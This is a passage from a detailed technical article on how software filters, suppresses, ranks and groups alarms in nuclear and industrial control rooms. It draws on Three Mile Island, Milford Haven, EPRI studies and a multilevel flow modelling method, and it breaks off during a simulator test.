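# AI alarm filtering and prioritisation in safety-critical control rooms

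## Alarms, alarm floods and emergency procedures

Alarm filtering and prioritisation is the automatic sorting of alarms before they reach the operators of a nuclear reactor, a chemical plant, a power grid or a similar installation. An alarm is a signal that a measured quantity or a piece of equipment has left its set limits and that an operator may need to act. In normal operation, alarms tend to come one at a time and the operator deals with each in turn. After a serious fault, hundreds can arrive within minutes. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than operators can read and act on them. Software can remove less important alarms or move them to a secondary screen, and it can rank alarms or group them by cause. All of this is called alarm processing. The oldest programs follow rules that engineers wrote. Newer ones learn from plant data, and some also advise operators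 on what to do next.

### How a reading becomes an alarm

An alarm system consists of sensors, processing equipment and displays. For example, a sensor might measure the flow in a pipe. The system compares the reading with a fixed value, called the setpoint. When the reading crosses the setpoint, a horn sounds and a message lights up. In older control rooms, each alarm has its own tile, which is a small engraved window on a panel. The tile flashes until an operator acknowledges the alarm. Newer rooms also show alarms as lines in a list or as coloured symbols on a diagram of the plant.

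Brookhaven National Laboratory's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), treats the alarm system and the operator as two detectors in series. The alarm system compares the reading with the setpoint, and the operator then judges whether the alarm is true. Because serious faults are rare, operators do not expect them and look for other signs before accepting that an alarm is real. This habit is sensible, but it takes time and makes the operator's response depend on how the setpoints are chosen. If a designer moves setpoints closer to normal values to avoid missing any faults, false alarms multiply and operators discount the true ones as well.

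The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) treats the operator's response to alarms as a line of defence between the ordinary automatic controls and the automatic trips, which shut down a machine or a whole plant. An operator who responds in time avoids the trip. Some alarms have no corresponding trip, so the operator's response is the last line of defence.

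One fault can set off many alarms. Florida Power Corporation's *ESC Annunciator Response* (1994), which contains 86 pages of instructions for the tiles on a single panel at the Crystal River 3 reactor in Florida, gives an example. Two booster pumps, one running and one on standby, supply cooling water to the mechanisms that move the control rods. If the running pump stops, a pump-trip alarm comes on. Once the flow has stayed below 140 gallons per minute for two seconds, the standby pump starts automatically, which raises a second alarm. If the flow is still low after five seconds, a low-flow alarm follows, and if the mechanisms warm up, the plant computer adds high-temperature alarms. The stopped pump is the root cause of all these alarms. The later ones are consequential alarms, which are true but only signal effects of a fault that another alarm has already signalled. Pumps, valves and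 tanks across a plant depend on one another for water, steam, electricity and compressed air, so the loss of one important supply can repeat this pattern in dozens of places at once.

Some alarms on the same panel come on without a fault. According to the instructions, when an operator shuts down one of the cooling fans in the reactor building, a valve closes about a minute later and a low-flow alarm comes on. Another tile, for leaks in the building's cooling water, lights for any of ten measuring points, so the operator has to look elsewhere to find out which one triggered it.

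### The crew

A small team handles alarms and emergencies in a typical nuclear control room. A reactor operator looks after the reactor and its cooling, and a turbine operator looks after the steam and electrical systems. A supervisor with a senior licence directs them, and in an emergency usually reads the procedure aloud while the operators carry out the steps and call back the readings. Field operators elsewhere in the plant inspect equipment and work valves by hand. Since 1979, American crews have also had a shift technical advisor, an engineer who independently assesses the state of the plant.

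In a longer emergency, the operators get help from outside the control room. *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (Eisenhut, 1983) set out the NRC's requirements for every American reactor owner, including an on-site technical support centre. Its engineers and managers advise the crew and relieve the operators of "peripheral duties and communications". In the first minutes, when alarms come fastest, the few people already on shift have to work without this help.

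### Three Mile Island

Alarm overload became a recognised safety problem on 28 March 1979, with the accident at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Four men managed the first stages of the accident: William Zewe, the shift supervisor for both reactors; Fred Scheimann, the foreman for the second reactor; and the control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust.

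Just after four in the morning the pumps that fed water to the steam generators tripped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened, and eight seconds after the first pump trip the reactor shut itself down. So far the plant had responded as designed. Five seconds later the pressure had fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed only that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Coolant drained through the open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

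The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were where the operators could not see them. The commission also found that Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had never systematically examined how well the control room would work in a serious accident.

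The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, examined the alarms in more detail. Its report, as quoted by Brookhaven National Laboratory, said they were of little use that morning because so many were flashing and because of their "almost random locations". Important alarms sounded the same as the rest, and a single button silenced every sound and stopped every light from flashing. An operator who pressed it for quiet also lost the flashing that identified new alarms. Faust later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

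The operators had useful signals. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, which was a clear sign of a leak. The drain pipe from the relief valve was also hot. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another called for closing the backup valve at 130°F. But the pipe had run close to 200°F for some time because of an earlier small leak, and the crew dismissed the reading. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. By the time the operators closed the backup valve, at 6:22, the water had dropped below the top of the core.

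The alarm flood explains only part of this accident. Two minutes in, emergency pumps had automatically begun to inject about 1,000 gallons a minute, which would have kept the core covered. Frederick shut one pump down and throttled the other because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure, and operators were trained to avoid filling the system completely. The level was rising because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressuriser. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had analysed this combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before, but the President's Commission found that nobody passed the analysis on to the companies that ran the plants. Sorting the alarms would not have corrected the training or the misleading valve light. It might have made the sump alarm stand out, which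 would have been a smaller benefit, but not a trivial one with the core at risk.

### Milford Haven and the alarm-rate benchmarks

Computers initially made alarm floods worse, though they later helped reduce them. On a wall of alarm tiles, each new alarm needed wiring and space, so engineers often had to give up an existing alarm to add one. From the mid-1980s, digital control systems let them add an alarm by typing in a location and a value. Some engineers routinely set alarms at 20% and 80% of every variable's range.

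The best-known case is the explosion that followed a plant upset at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, roughly one every two and a half seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, the reverse of the error at Three Mile Island. The screens gave no overview of the process, the operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and the excessive alarms made their response less effective. The Energy Institute adds that a well-designed overview display might have helped them see what was happening. Here too the alarm flood was one of several causes, but it was worst when the operators most needed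 to compare readings.

The most widely used industry figures for how many alarms are too many come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 cover the same subject. The table gives the main EEMUA 191 figures as the Energy Institute reported them in 2016.

| Measure | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Average rate in steady running | Less than one alarm in 10 minutes: very likely acceptable. One in 5 minutes: manageable. More than one a minute: very likely unacceptable |
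| Alarms in 10 minutes of a plant upset | Under 10: should be manageable. 20 to 100: hard to cope with. Over 100: excessive, and operators are likely to abandon the alarm system |
| Share of upset time above the target of 10 alarms in 10 minutes | Less than 1% |
| Spread of priorities | 5% high, 15% medium, 80% low, with about 20 critical alarms in all |
| Alarms that stay on | Fewer than 10 on average |

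On this scale, a flood begins at more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. Milford Haven had about 250 alarms in 10 minutes, 25 times that threshold. Three Mile Island passed 100 alarms within the first few minutes. Faust's wish to throw the panel away matches the prediction in the table's top band.

The benchmarks measure how often alarms occur, but not whether they help operators. Companies trying to meet them usually start with their ten most frequent alarms. The most important alarms are normally among the rarest, and the Energy Institute warns that such a programme can leave them unexamined. Moving a setpoint outwards reduces the number of alarms without making the alarm easier to understand. Removing a duplicate may take away the cue that experienced operators use to recognise a particular problem. The Energy Institute also doubts that one approach suits every plant. An operator at a simple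 oil terminal can realistically respond to each high-priority alarm, but operators at a nuclear processing plant may have to read the pattern of alarms and respond to the kind of event it suggests.

### Three layers of instructions

Whatever the pattern of alarms suggests, a nuclear crew then follows written procedures. An article in Nuclear Engineering International by members of the owners' group for boiling water reactors, one of the two main Western reactor types, describes three kinds. An alarm response procedure covers a single alarm. An abnormal operating procedure covers a disturbance, such as the loss of a cooling-water system. After a reactor trip or another serious event, the crew uses emergency operating procedures to keep the core cooled while bringing the plant to a safe shutdown. American operators must pass written and simulator examinations that include them.

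The Crystal River panel shows how the layers connect. One of its tiles reads "SW surge tank level high/low". The surge tank holds a reserve of cooling water, and the low-level alarm comes on when the level drops below 8 feet 6 inches. The page from Florida Power Corporation first lists two other alarms that can confirm this one is true, one for low nitrogen pressure and one for low pressure in the cooling-water system. The operator must then refill the tank as necessary, look for the cause, and turn to AP-330, the abnormal procedure for loss of this cooling water. If the automatic system that isolates the reactor building has operated and is in bypass, the operator must also close the cooling-water valves to the main coolant pumps. According to a note on the page, the cause may be leaking relief valves, and running more than one pump can raise the pressure enough to make them leak.

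The same tile lights when the tank is too full, above 11 feet 6 inches. A high level points to a different fault, water leaking into the system from coolers that serve the reactor's own circuit, and one of the confirming signs is a radiation alarm. The operator's first task is therefore to find out whether the level is high or low. Both signs that confirm a low level are also alarms, so a program that hid them as consequences of the low level would remove the evidence that the procedure relies on.

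More serious alarms lead straight to the top layer. A tile labelled "RC-1 high press bistable trip" lights when the reactor's coolant pressure falls below 1,500 pounds per square inch, and the only operator action is to refer to the emergency operating procedure. Although the alarm is for low pressure, "high press" apparently refers to high-pressure injection, the emergency pumps that start when two of three such channels trip. Such wording was an old complaint. Cornell (1979), in a draft for the Rogovin inquiry, noted that the names in procedures usually differed from the labels on the panels.

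### From naming the accident to reading the symptoms

Before 1979, emergency procedures were mostly event-based, with a separate procedure for each type of accident, such as a loss of coolant or a broken steam line. The crew had to identify the accident before it could choose a procedure. A crew that misidentified the accident would follow the wrong procedure, and there might be none for two unrelated faults at once. At Three Mile Island, the crew began with what looked like a turbine trip, then met a combination of readings they had never seen at work or in simulator training. George Kunder, the technical superintendent, who arrived at about 4:45, had never seen the pressuriser level so high with the pressure so low.

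The NRC responded by making the first steps independent of the diagnosis. Eisenhut told reactor owners to reanalyse their accidents and write new procedures that would work for a broad range of events, including multiple failures and operator errors, "without the need to diagnose specific events". These are usually called symptom-based procedures. The crew compares plant readings with written limits and acts on the result, whatever the cause may be. In modern procedures for reactors of the Three Mile Island type, for instance, the crew may stop emergency injection only if the coolant is safely below its boiling point and several other conditions hold. Under that rule, a rising pressuriser level alone would not have justified throttling the pumps. The boiling water reactor owners' group adds in Nuclear Engineering International that because its procedures start from instrument readings, they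 also cover sequences of events that are very improbable according to risk calculations.

Behind the symptoms stand the critical safety functions, the few conditions that must hold to protect the reactor and the people around it. Eisenhut lists five on which the crew must have information:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- cooling of the core and removal of heat from the coolant
- integrity of the reactor's coolant system
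- control of radioactivity
- the condition of the containment

Every American control room had to have a safety parameter display, a screen that continuously shows a small set of readings from which the crew can judge these functions. An alarm panel has hundreds of separate signals, whereas this display is meant to let the crew see quickly whether the plant is safe. The NRC wanted it soon and kept the technical requirements modest. The display supplemented the qualified instruments and did not have to withstand an earthquake or the failure of a single component. In return, owners had to train their operators to handle accidents both with and without it.

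Symptom-based procedures let a crew keep water in the core while it works out what is wrong, but the crew still has to diagnose the fault. At Three Mile Island, the loss of coolant ended only when somebody closed the backup valve, either because they suspected the relief valve or because they had run out of other ideas. Frederick gave the second explanation in part of his testimony. Most of the case for better alarm processing is that it would help crews find the fault.

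After Chernobyl, the American nuclear industry voluntarily wrote severe accident guidelines for events that the emergency procedures do not cover. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required plans for fires or explosions that destroy large parts of a plant. These plans apply when the normal command structure has broken down. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi led the boiling water reactor owners' group to revise its guidelines in 2013. Lowering the reactor's pressure is a standard emergency step, but it can also disable the steam-driven pumps that keep the core cool when electric power is gone. Under the revised guidelines, according to the Nuclear Engineering International article, the crew stops lowering the pressure if going further would disable the systems that cool the core.

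## Rules that filter, suppress or rank alarms

Brookhaven National Laboratory defines three ways that software for reducing alarm floods can handle the alarms its rules mark as unimportant. Filtering eliminates these alarms, so operators cannot see them at all. Suppression keeps them off the main display, but operators can call them up, and the system can bring them back automatically when plant conditions change. Prioritisation shows all alarms, ranked by importance. Engineers often use "filtering" and "suppression" interchangeably, so a product described as a filter may still keep the hidden alarms on another screen.

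The difference matters when an operator needs a hidden alarm. At Crystal River, an alarm for low nitrogen pressure helps confirm that the surge tank is low. If software filters the nitrogen alarm, an operator who sees its tile dark cannot tell whether the pressure is normal. If software suppresses the alarm, the operator can find it in another list but has to look for it at a busy moment. Under prioritisation, the alarm is on the screen, possibly among a hundred others that the operator must read past.

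Filtering removes the distraction, but designers have to be sure that their rules work in every plant condition. Suppression is less risky because operators can still retrieve the hidden alarms. But Brookhaven National Laboratory warns that "designers cannot anticipate all possible plant disturbances", so a suppressed alarm may matter when nobody is looking at it. Prioritisation hides nothing, but operators must do the last part of the sorting by eye. Engineers can combine any of these treatments with any set of rules. In the laboratory's simulator tests, the same rules either hid an alarm until an operator asked for it or moved it silently to a separate low-priority list.

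### Nine techniques in four classes

The system checks the signals before it applies any rule about importance. It can compare several sensors that measure the same thing and ignore one that has failed. It can also wait a few seconds before raising an alarm, in case the reading has crossed the setpoint only for a moment. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a report from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes a simulated rupture of a steam generator tube that produced 456 alarm events, counting each time an alarm came on or cleared. Two low-flow alarms that kept switching on and off accounted for about 300 of them. In most cases a five-second delay was enough to stop such repeats, but it also means that the operator hears of a real fault five seconds later.

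The remaining alarms then go through rules that Brookhaven National Laboratory sorts into four classes, with nine techniques in all.

Nuisance processing removes alarms that have no operational importance. One technique separates status messages from alarms. The automatic start of a standby pump may be worth knowing about but calls for no action. EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005), a set of design requirements, recommends sending such messages to an overview display with a brief chime. Another technique uses the plant's operating mode. Low pressure in a system may be abnormal at full power but expected during start-up, so a rule hides the alarm then. In the United States, pressurised water reactors typically have six official modes, from power operation to refuelling. None of them covers the minutes after a reactor trip, so a rule based only on these modes does little to reduce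 the alarm flood that follows. EPRI suggested adding a post-trip mode that begins automatically with a valid trip signal.

Redundant processing deals with alarms that are true but add nothing new. Its three techniques are:

- **Several setpoints on one variable.** When the water in a steam generator passes the "high-high" setpoint, the rule hides the earlier "high" alarm.
- **Equipment state.** The rule hides alarms that belong to a known situation, such as a stopped pump. Low pressure at a pump's outlet, for example, raises an alarm only if the pump is running and has had time to build up pressure.
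- **Cause and effect.** The rule shows the alarm for the cause, such as "pump trip", and hides the alarm for the effect, such as "low flow".

The setpoint rule is usually harmless in a list of messages, but it can mislead operators on a wall of tiles. Operators use tiles as indicator lights and take a dark "level low" tile to mean that the level is not low. If the tile is dark because the level has fallen further and a "low-low" tile has replaced it, an operator who glances at the dark tile can misjudge the level. EPRI therefore advises designers to choose the display and the rules together. A tile on a computer screen can avoid the problem by changing its text as the level falls.

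Significance processing has a single technique, which hides minor alarms during a major event. For example, if the reactor fails to shut down when it should, the rule hides alarms for small disturbances in the steam and turbine systems, which can wait. These alarms may be unrelated to the main event, so the rule relies entirely on a judgement about which alarms matter less.

Generation processing adds alarms. A hierarchical rule combines signals from individual components into one alarm for a whole system, such as an alarm that the auxiliary feedwater system is unavailable. An event rule recognises the pattern of alarms that usually follows a particular fault and identifies the fault. When a series of electrical panels loses power, such a rule could identify the breaker that opened first. A third kind of rule raises an alarm when an expected event or alarm does not occur, for example when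 the control rods do not all reach the bottom of the core within a set time after a reactor trip. These rules can direct attention to things that a busy crew would miss, but Brookhaven National Laboratory notes the paradox that rules meant to relieve alarm overload also increase the number of alarms.

### A pump trip, rule by rule

An invented example shows how the rules work together. A plant at full power cools some of its equipment with water from pump A, and pump B is on standby. Pump A's motor fails. Pump B starts automatically, but its outlet valve takes most of a minute to open, so the flow drops before it recovers. During that minute twelve alarms come on, including "pump A tripped". The table shows what happens to the other eleven as the system applies six rules in turn.

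| Rule | Alarms it hides | Alarms left | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status separation | Pump B started; pump B outlet valve open | 10 | A normal automatic start needs no action |
| Plant mode | Low pressure in the branch to the shutdown cooler | 9 | The system has the right mode, and nobody needs that cooler at full power |
| Several setpoints | Flow low; water temperature high | 7 | The more severe alarm stays visible |
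| Equipment state | Pump A outlet pressure low; pump A oil pressure low | 5 | Pump A really has stopped, and both readings are normal for a stopped pump |
| Cause and effect | Flow very low; water temperature very high; air compressor hot | 2 | The pump trip is the only cause of all three |
| Relative significance | Ventilation filter clogged | 1 | The filter can wait |

The main display now shows only the root cause, "pump A tripped". Once pump B delivers full flow, the hidden flow and temperature alarms clear by themselves. The crew can send someone to check the motor without having to read eleven other messages that would not have changed their response.

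If a valve further along the pipe has also drifted almost shut, the flow stays very low even after pump B has reached full speed. The same twelve alarms come on in the first minute, the same rules apply, and the main display shows the same single line, but this time the line is incomplete. Equipment is overheating, and a crew that has seen pump B start before may well assume that the problem is over.

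The cause-and-effect rule hides the second fault. Because pump A is still stopped, the rule still treats the low flow as a consequence of the trip, although pump B should have restored the flow. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but combining them makes the problem slightly worse. The setpoint rule removes the milder "flow low" alarm on the assumption that "flow very low" will remain visible, and the cause-and-effect rule then removes that alarm too.

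The harm this does depends on what happens to hidden alarms. Under strict filtering, the alarm display is identical for a simple pump trip and one with a blocked pipe. The flow gauge still shows the actual flow, but nothing draws attention to it. Under suppression, an operator who opens the second list after two minutes finds "flow very low" still there and has reason to ask why. Under prioritisation, that alarm is already on a screen, in the low-priority part.

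Two repairs are better than relying on somebody to open a list. Designers can put a time limit on the rule, so that the flow alarm returns if it has not cleared within a minute or so. EPRI notes that suppression triggered by an event may need either such a limit or a manual reset, because an alarm that means nothing just after the event can become valid again later. Designers could also add a new alarm, "flow not restored after pump B start". This alarm would work for a closed valve, a leak or a broken pump shaft, because it depends only on whether flow returns. However, designers would have to write a similar alarm for every automatic recovery in the plant.

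Engineers can derive such rules in two ways. They can run an event on the simulator, see which alarms come on and remove the ones that nobody needs, or they can work out from each system's design which readings are normal in each of its states. Rules derived from the design take more work but should also hold in events that nobody has simulated. Even so, EPRI warns that operators may need an alarm in an unanticipated situation after the logic has prevented it completely.

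### How many alarms the rules remove

The rules remove many alarms on real and simulated plants, though the number varies greatly with the event. Brookhaven National Laboratory ran its tests on a full plant simulator at the Halden Reactor Project, a research organisation in Norway. In these tests, rules against nuisance alarms reduced the number of alarms to about half of the original, and adding the setpoint and cause-and-effect rules reduced it to about a quarter.

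EPRI reported on 20 simulated events at three American pressurised water reactor plants. Engineers applied time delays, the setpoint rule, a rule that merged duplicate alarms from parallel measuring channels, and a rule that hid the normal consequences of a reactor trip or of the start of emergency injection. After a simple manual trip, this combination removed between 85% and 91% of alarm events. After a loss of outside power, it removed only 29% at one plant and 22% at another, where 157 of 195 alarms were still on. That number exceeds the level at which, according to EEMUA 191, operators are likely to abandon the alarm system.

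Hiding the normal consequences of an event reduced alarms by an average of 47%, against 13% for merging duplicates and 7% for the setpoint rule. But the engineers had written no rules for the electrical system, because that would have required a closer study than the project allowed, so the results leave open whether this treatment would work for electrical failures. They do show that a set of rules is weak in any kind of event the engineers have not worked through, which here included a loss of power, one of the more dangerous events at a nuclear plant.

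Logs from real trips showed a similar pattern. In one, operators manually shut down a pressurised water reactor because of a problem with one of its coolant pumps. Of the 316 messages in the log, nearly 150 came from 17 alarms on the feedwater heaters, where water levels fluctuate after a trip.

EPRI tried a simple method on this log. It compared three trips at the same site and treated any alarm that had occurred in at least two of them as normal after a trip. It then removed these alarms, along with repeats and messages about alarms clearing. The seventeen remaining lines included two warnings about the troubled pump's shaft, which had come on more than ten minutes before the trip. They also included the pump's breaker opening 35 seconds after the trip, followed about a second later by low-flow alarms from three separate measuring channels. A cause-and-effect rule could also have hidden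 the three low-flow alarms, but there was little need with only seventeen lines to read, and the alarms were useful confirmation that the flow had dropped.

The method needed no model of the plant and no expert review. A spreadsheet macro chose the normal alarms, and it probably should have included some of the seventeen. At a second site, with boiling water reactors, the method cut more than 500 alarm events to about 250 and 220 for two fairly ordinary trips. It was less effective for a third trip, which included a loss of outside power, and 1,062 of 1,364 events remained.

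The same comparison can reveal missing alarms. If the reactor's low-level alarms always arrive within 20 seconds of a trip, the system can flag one that has not arrived after 30. EPRI proposed this as an extension of its method. It also preferred to display the full list with the unusual alarms in red, so that operators could still see an alarm wrongly classed as normal, though it would not be highlighted.

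### Early expert systems

By the 1980s, engineers were programming such rules, often as expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and apply them to incoming data. *Practical alarm filtering*, an article in the journal InTech, describes one from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, a US government research centre, that both ranked alarms and reduced their number. Engineers wrote it in LISP, a programming language then popular in artificial intelligence research. They installed it first at a pressurised water reactor and then at a chemical processing facility, where it cut the number of alarm messages by 90%.

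That is close to the reduction EPRI later found for a simple reactor trip, and it shows the rules could work outside nuclear power. But it is only a count of the alarms removed. In the invented pump example, the rules removed eleven of twelve alarms (92%) both when the display was right and when it hid a closed valve.

Other groups built similar systems, including HALO (Handling Alarms with Logic) at Halden and Mitsubishi's Dynamic Priorities Alarm System. Researchers tested both with operators. The Alarm Processing and Diagnostic System (APDS), which grew out of research with EPRI, was instead designed to keep the alarm list to a single screen however many alarms arrived.

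APDS first gave each alarm a fixed rank within its own system. The rank depended on whether the alarm concerned the whole system or one component, whether it directly affected operation, and how quickly somebody had to respond. APDS then ranked the systems themselves according to the plant's operating mode, since a system that is vital at full power may be idle during shutdown. It combined the two ranks to give every alarm one of four priorities. When few alarms were on, the screen showed them all. As more arrived, APDS removed those with the lowest priority first until the rest fitted.

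APDS kept the list to about one screen, but it often kept the wrong alarms. Plant operators who reviewed the results said that about 30% of the alarms it removed should have stayed, because they might help in the short term to diagnose the event or judge the state of the plant. They also said that about half of the alarms it displayed could have been removed, many of which were normal consequences of the event. When testers added alarms from a second, unrelated fault, APDS sometimes removed them because their priority was low. APDS ranked each alarm by its importance to its own system, regardless of whether the alarm would be expected in that event. EPRI concluded that APDS should also use rules about events, and that operators should be able to call up whatever it removed.

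### Slow adoption in American plants

By 2003, after two decades of such work, very few operating American plants had adopted alarm processing. EPRI gave two main reasons. Many control rooms still had conventional tile panels, which have little or no capacity for logic that depends on the state of other equipment. Plants that had bought new computer systems, which can run such logic, typically left the processing features unused.

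The larger obstacle was writing the rules. Somebody has to review every alarm in the plant, decide when it is meaningful, and design and verify the logic. Estimates for such a project started at $200,000 to $300,000. A nuclear plant could afford that, but much of the money paid for the time of experienced operators and engineers, who had other work to do. Among the limited exceptions, one plant with a new computer system hid some alarms according to operating mode, and its operators were reportedly pleased.

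New computers could also make the alarm flood worse, because they make it easy to add alarms and their self-checking functions report many small faults in the computer system itself. EPRI advised plants to begin modestly by giving every new alarm sensible logic from the start, improving old ones over time, and using simulator runs to find the groups of alarms that contribute most to floods. It also warned against any scheme too complex for operators to understand, since an operator who does not know why an alarm is absent cannot judge what its absence means.

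EPRI's more ambitious 2005 requirements called for every alarm to take account of the state of the plant and of the equipment it concerned. Faults that only a technician could repair were to go to a maintenance screen. If friction increased in a valve that still worked, for example, the system would notify maintenance staff but might not notify operators. Setpoints and priorities could change with the operating mode, and operators could check beforehand which new alarms a mode change would bring. An alarm that nobody had dealt with could move to a higher priority after a set time, although EPRI preferred a new alarm tied to the worsening condition.

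Several of these requirements guard against the errors that rules can introduce. Operators had to be able to view suppressed alarms on demand. If the system silenced an alarm because it was switching on and off too quickly, the display had to show this, and the alarm had to return if the reading moved well past the alarm setpoint. EPRI also advised against relying on prioritisation alone. Designers usually fix an alarm's priority in advance, even though its urgency depends on what else is happening. No system then on the market necessarily met all the requirements.

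### Newer control rooms

Newer plants combine these ideas in different proportions. An advanced boiling water reactor in Japan, which EPRI described in 2003, relies on layout and ranking and uses no elaborate rules to remove alarms. Large fixed tiles, visible to the whole crew, show the plant's most important alarms. Another set of tiles, above a wall-sized diagram, shows the condition of each system, with colours that distinguish a failed system from one with a minor fault or a change of status. Alarms for individual components are on screens that operators open through a menu. The crew can start with the systems that have failed and work down to the cause. This design avoids the closed-valve problem because no rule hides the low flow, but the operators have to find the low flow themselves.

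Scarola, Jamison and colleagues combined a similar layout with rules in *Dynamic alarm presentation in a nuclear plant control room*, a patent from the American reactor builder Combustion Engineering. Their control room has a limited number of fixed tiles with three levels of priority. The system removes unnecessary and redundant alarms based on the state of the plant and its equipment. It first checks sensor readings against one another so that a failed instrument is not mistaken for a fault in the plant. The patent also addresses one of the complaints from Three Mile Island, where a single button permanently stopped all the flashing. In the patented system, an operator can pause the flashing and resume it later, and reminder tones continue until someone has acknowledged every alarm.

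Older plants have also received new alarm systems. The two-reactor Beznau plant in Switzerland installed a computer-based system called AWARE during a modernisation in the 1990s. It replaced engraved tiles with twelve panels of small text displays above the control desk, where the message in each position could change as alarms came and went. *Software-based Annunciator Replacement* (Simmons, 2015), written by an engineer at the supplier, Westinghouse, describes AWARE's successor, AWARE+. The AWARE+ software is based on an alarm system that Westinghouse first developed for the Shin Kori 3 and 4 reactors in South Korea.

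At Beznau, the owner wanted the new system to behave almost exactly like the old one, so that operators would need little retraining. Westinghouse moved the alarm logic from a central server to pairs of controllers, one of which can take over if the other fails, and kept the calculations in their original order. A large monitor replaced each panel. This made the messages easier to read, but a monitor failure can now remove all the alarms on a panel at once, even though no rule has suppressed them. Operators can still find them at their workstations, and a blinking circle on each monitor shows that the picture is still updating.

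## Grouping alarms by their cause

A hand-written cause-and-effect rule covers one connection that an engineer thought of in advance, such as a pump trip that lowers a flow. More advanced software works out the connections itself, tracing a large set of alarms back to one suspected root cause and showing the operator that cause with its alarms grouped underneath. To do this, it needs a model of how faults spread through the plant. Engineers can supply a causal model, which maps how parts of the plant affect one another, or a program can learn patterns from records of past or simulated events.

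Song, Reinartz and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *MFM-based alarm root-cause analysis and ranking for nuclear power plants*. They work at the Technical University of Denmark and at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, which runs the Halden Reactor Project. They point out that better setpoints cannot prevent a flood of consequential alarms, because every alarm in it is correct.

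### Modelling what each part is for

Song and colleagues use multilevel flow modelling, a method that describes a plant by the purposes of its parts. Engineers use a few standard functions to model the flows of mass and energy. A source supplies water or heat, a transport moves it, a storage holds it and a sink receives it. A barrier keeps two things apart. Most functions can be high, normal or low, while a barrier is either normal or breached. A high or low alarm from a sensor that measures a function determines that function's state.

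The "levels" in the name are levels of purpose. In Song and colleagues' example of a watermill, flowing water turns a wheel, which grinds grain. Too little water leads to too little grinding, but in the model a fault in the grinding does not reduce the water supply. Within a single flow, however, effects can run both ways. A fuller tank pushes more water out, and a larger outflow leaves less water in the tank.

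Engineers build these models from piping diagrams, operating procedures and safety studies. The models need no records of past accidents, because they describe how the plant should work and treat every alarm as a departure from that. In principle, they can therefore handle an event that nobody has seen before, if they include the affected equipment.

The next step is to convert the model into a signed directed graph. Each function becomes a point in the graph, and each effect becomes an arrow from cause to effect with a plus or minus sign. If +1 stands for high, 0 for normal and −1 for low, the rule for every arrow is:

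state of the effect = sign of the arrow × state of the cause

For example, a charging pump draws water from a reservoir called the volume control tank and feeds it into the reactor's coolant circuit. A plus arrow links low charging flow to a low level in the pressuriser, and another plus arrow leads to low pressure. A minus arrow links low charging flow to a high level in the volume control tank, because water that would normally leave the tank stays there. A failed pump therefore produces its own pattern of high and low readings.

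The conversion works only if each effect always acts in the same direction. The signs also leave out the size and speed of a change, so a slight drop in flow looks the same as a complete loss.

### Tracing alarms back to a cause

For each alarm, the program follows the arrows backwards to every state that could have produced it. In the reactor model, this gives up to fifty candidates for a single alarm, although many are the same cause reached by a different route. The program then follows the arrows forwards from each candidate to predict which other readings should be high or low. It looks for the fewest causes that explain the most alarms. In the watermill example, which has one low alarm and one high alarm, only one candidate leads to both.

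Larsson's earlier algorithm, which other groups have applied to power grids and reactor simulators, separated primary alarms from consequential ones but could only identify a root cause from among the alarms that had come on. The newer program can also identify a fault that no sensor measures directly, such as a leak.

Following the arrows can produce contradictory predictions. A low flow may affect another flow by two routes, one that lowers it and one that raises it. The graph does not show which effect is stronger, so the program keeps both possibilities until a reading rules one out.

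Feedback causes a different problem. If the flow out of a tank is high, the level falls, and the lower level then reduces the flow. If the program followed this loop all the way round, it would predict a low flow, contradicting the high flow observed. The program gives precedence to the initial effect and stops before the contradiction. This is reasonable early in a fault, but an automatic controller may later bring a reading back to normal while the fault is still present. The graph can't predict this because it contains no timing information.

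### Scoring the candidates

A flood usually leaves several candidates. Song and colleagues rank them with questions that an operator might ask: how many alarms the cause explains, how many it leaves unexplained, and which alarms should have appeared but have not. They tried two scores. The simpler one counts the explained alarms, *e*:

R₁ = e

The other also takes account of alarms that do not fit:

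R₂ = e² / (o × x)

Here *x* is the number of readings that the cause should have disturbed. The meaning of *o* is less clear. Its full name in the paper, "n observed", suggests the number of alarms present. On that interpretation, R₂ is the share of present alarms that the cause explains, multiplied by the share of predicted alarms that have appeared. But the paper also describes *o* as a count of mismatches that drops to zero for a perfect candidate, making the score infinite. In the worked example, *e* is 5, *o* is 6 and *x* is 11, so R₂ is 25/66, or 0.38, and these numbers fit either interpretation.

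R₂ can separate candidates that have the same R₁. Another candidate that explained the same five alarms but should have disturbed only six readings would also have an R₁ of 5, but its R₂ would be 25/36, or 0.69, if *o* is the number of alarms present. However, the penalty for missing alarms lowers the correct cause's score if a sensor has failed or a filter has removed an alarm before the analysis. The program should therefore receive the unfiltered alarms.

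### Three faults on a reactor simulator

Song and colleagues tested the program at Halden on a full simulator of an American pressurised water reactor. Their model covered only the reactor coolant system, with 14 sensors. Tracing back every possible alarm gave 25 candidate causes, including a leak in a coolant loop, a faulty spray valve and too much or too little boron in the coolant. The researchers introduced one fault at a time while an experienced operator ran the plant.

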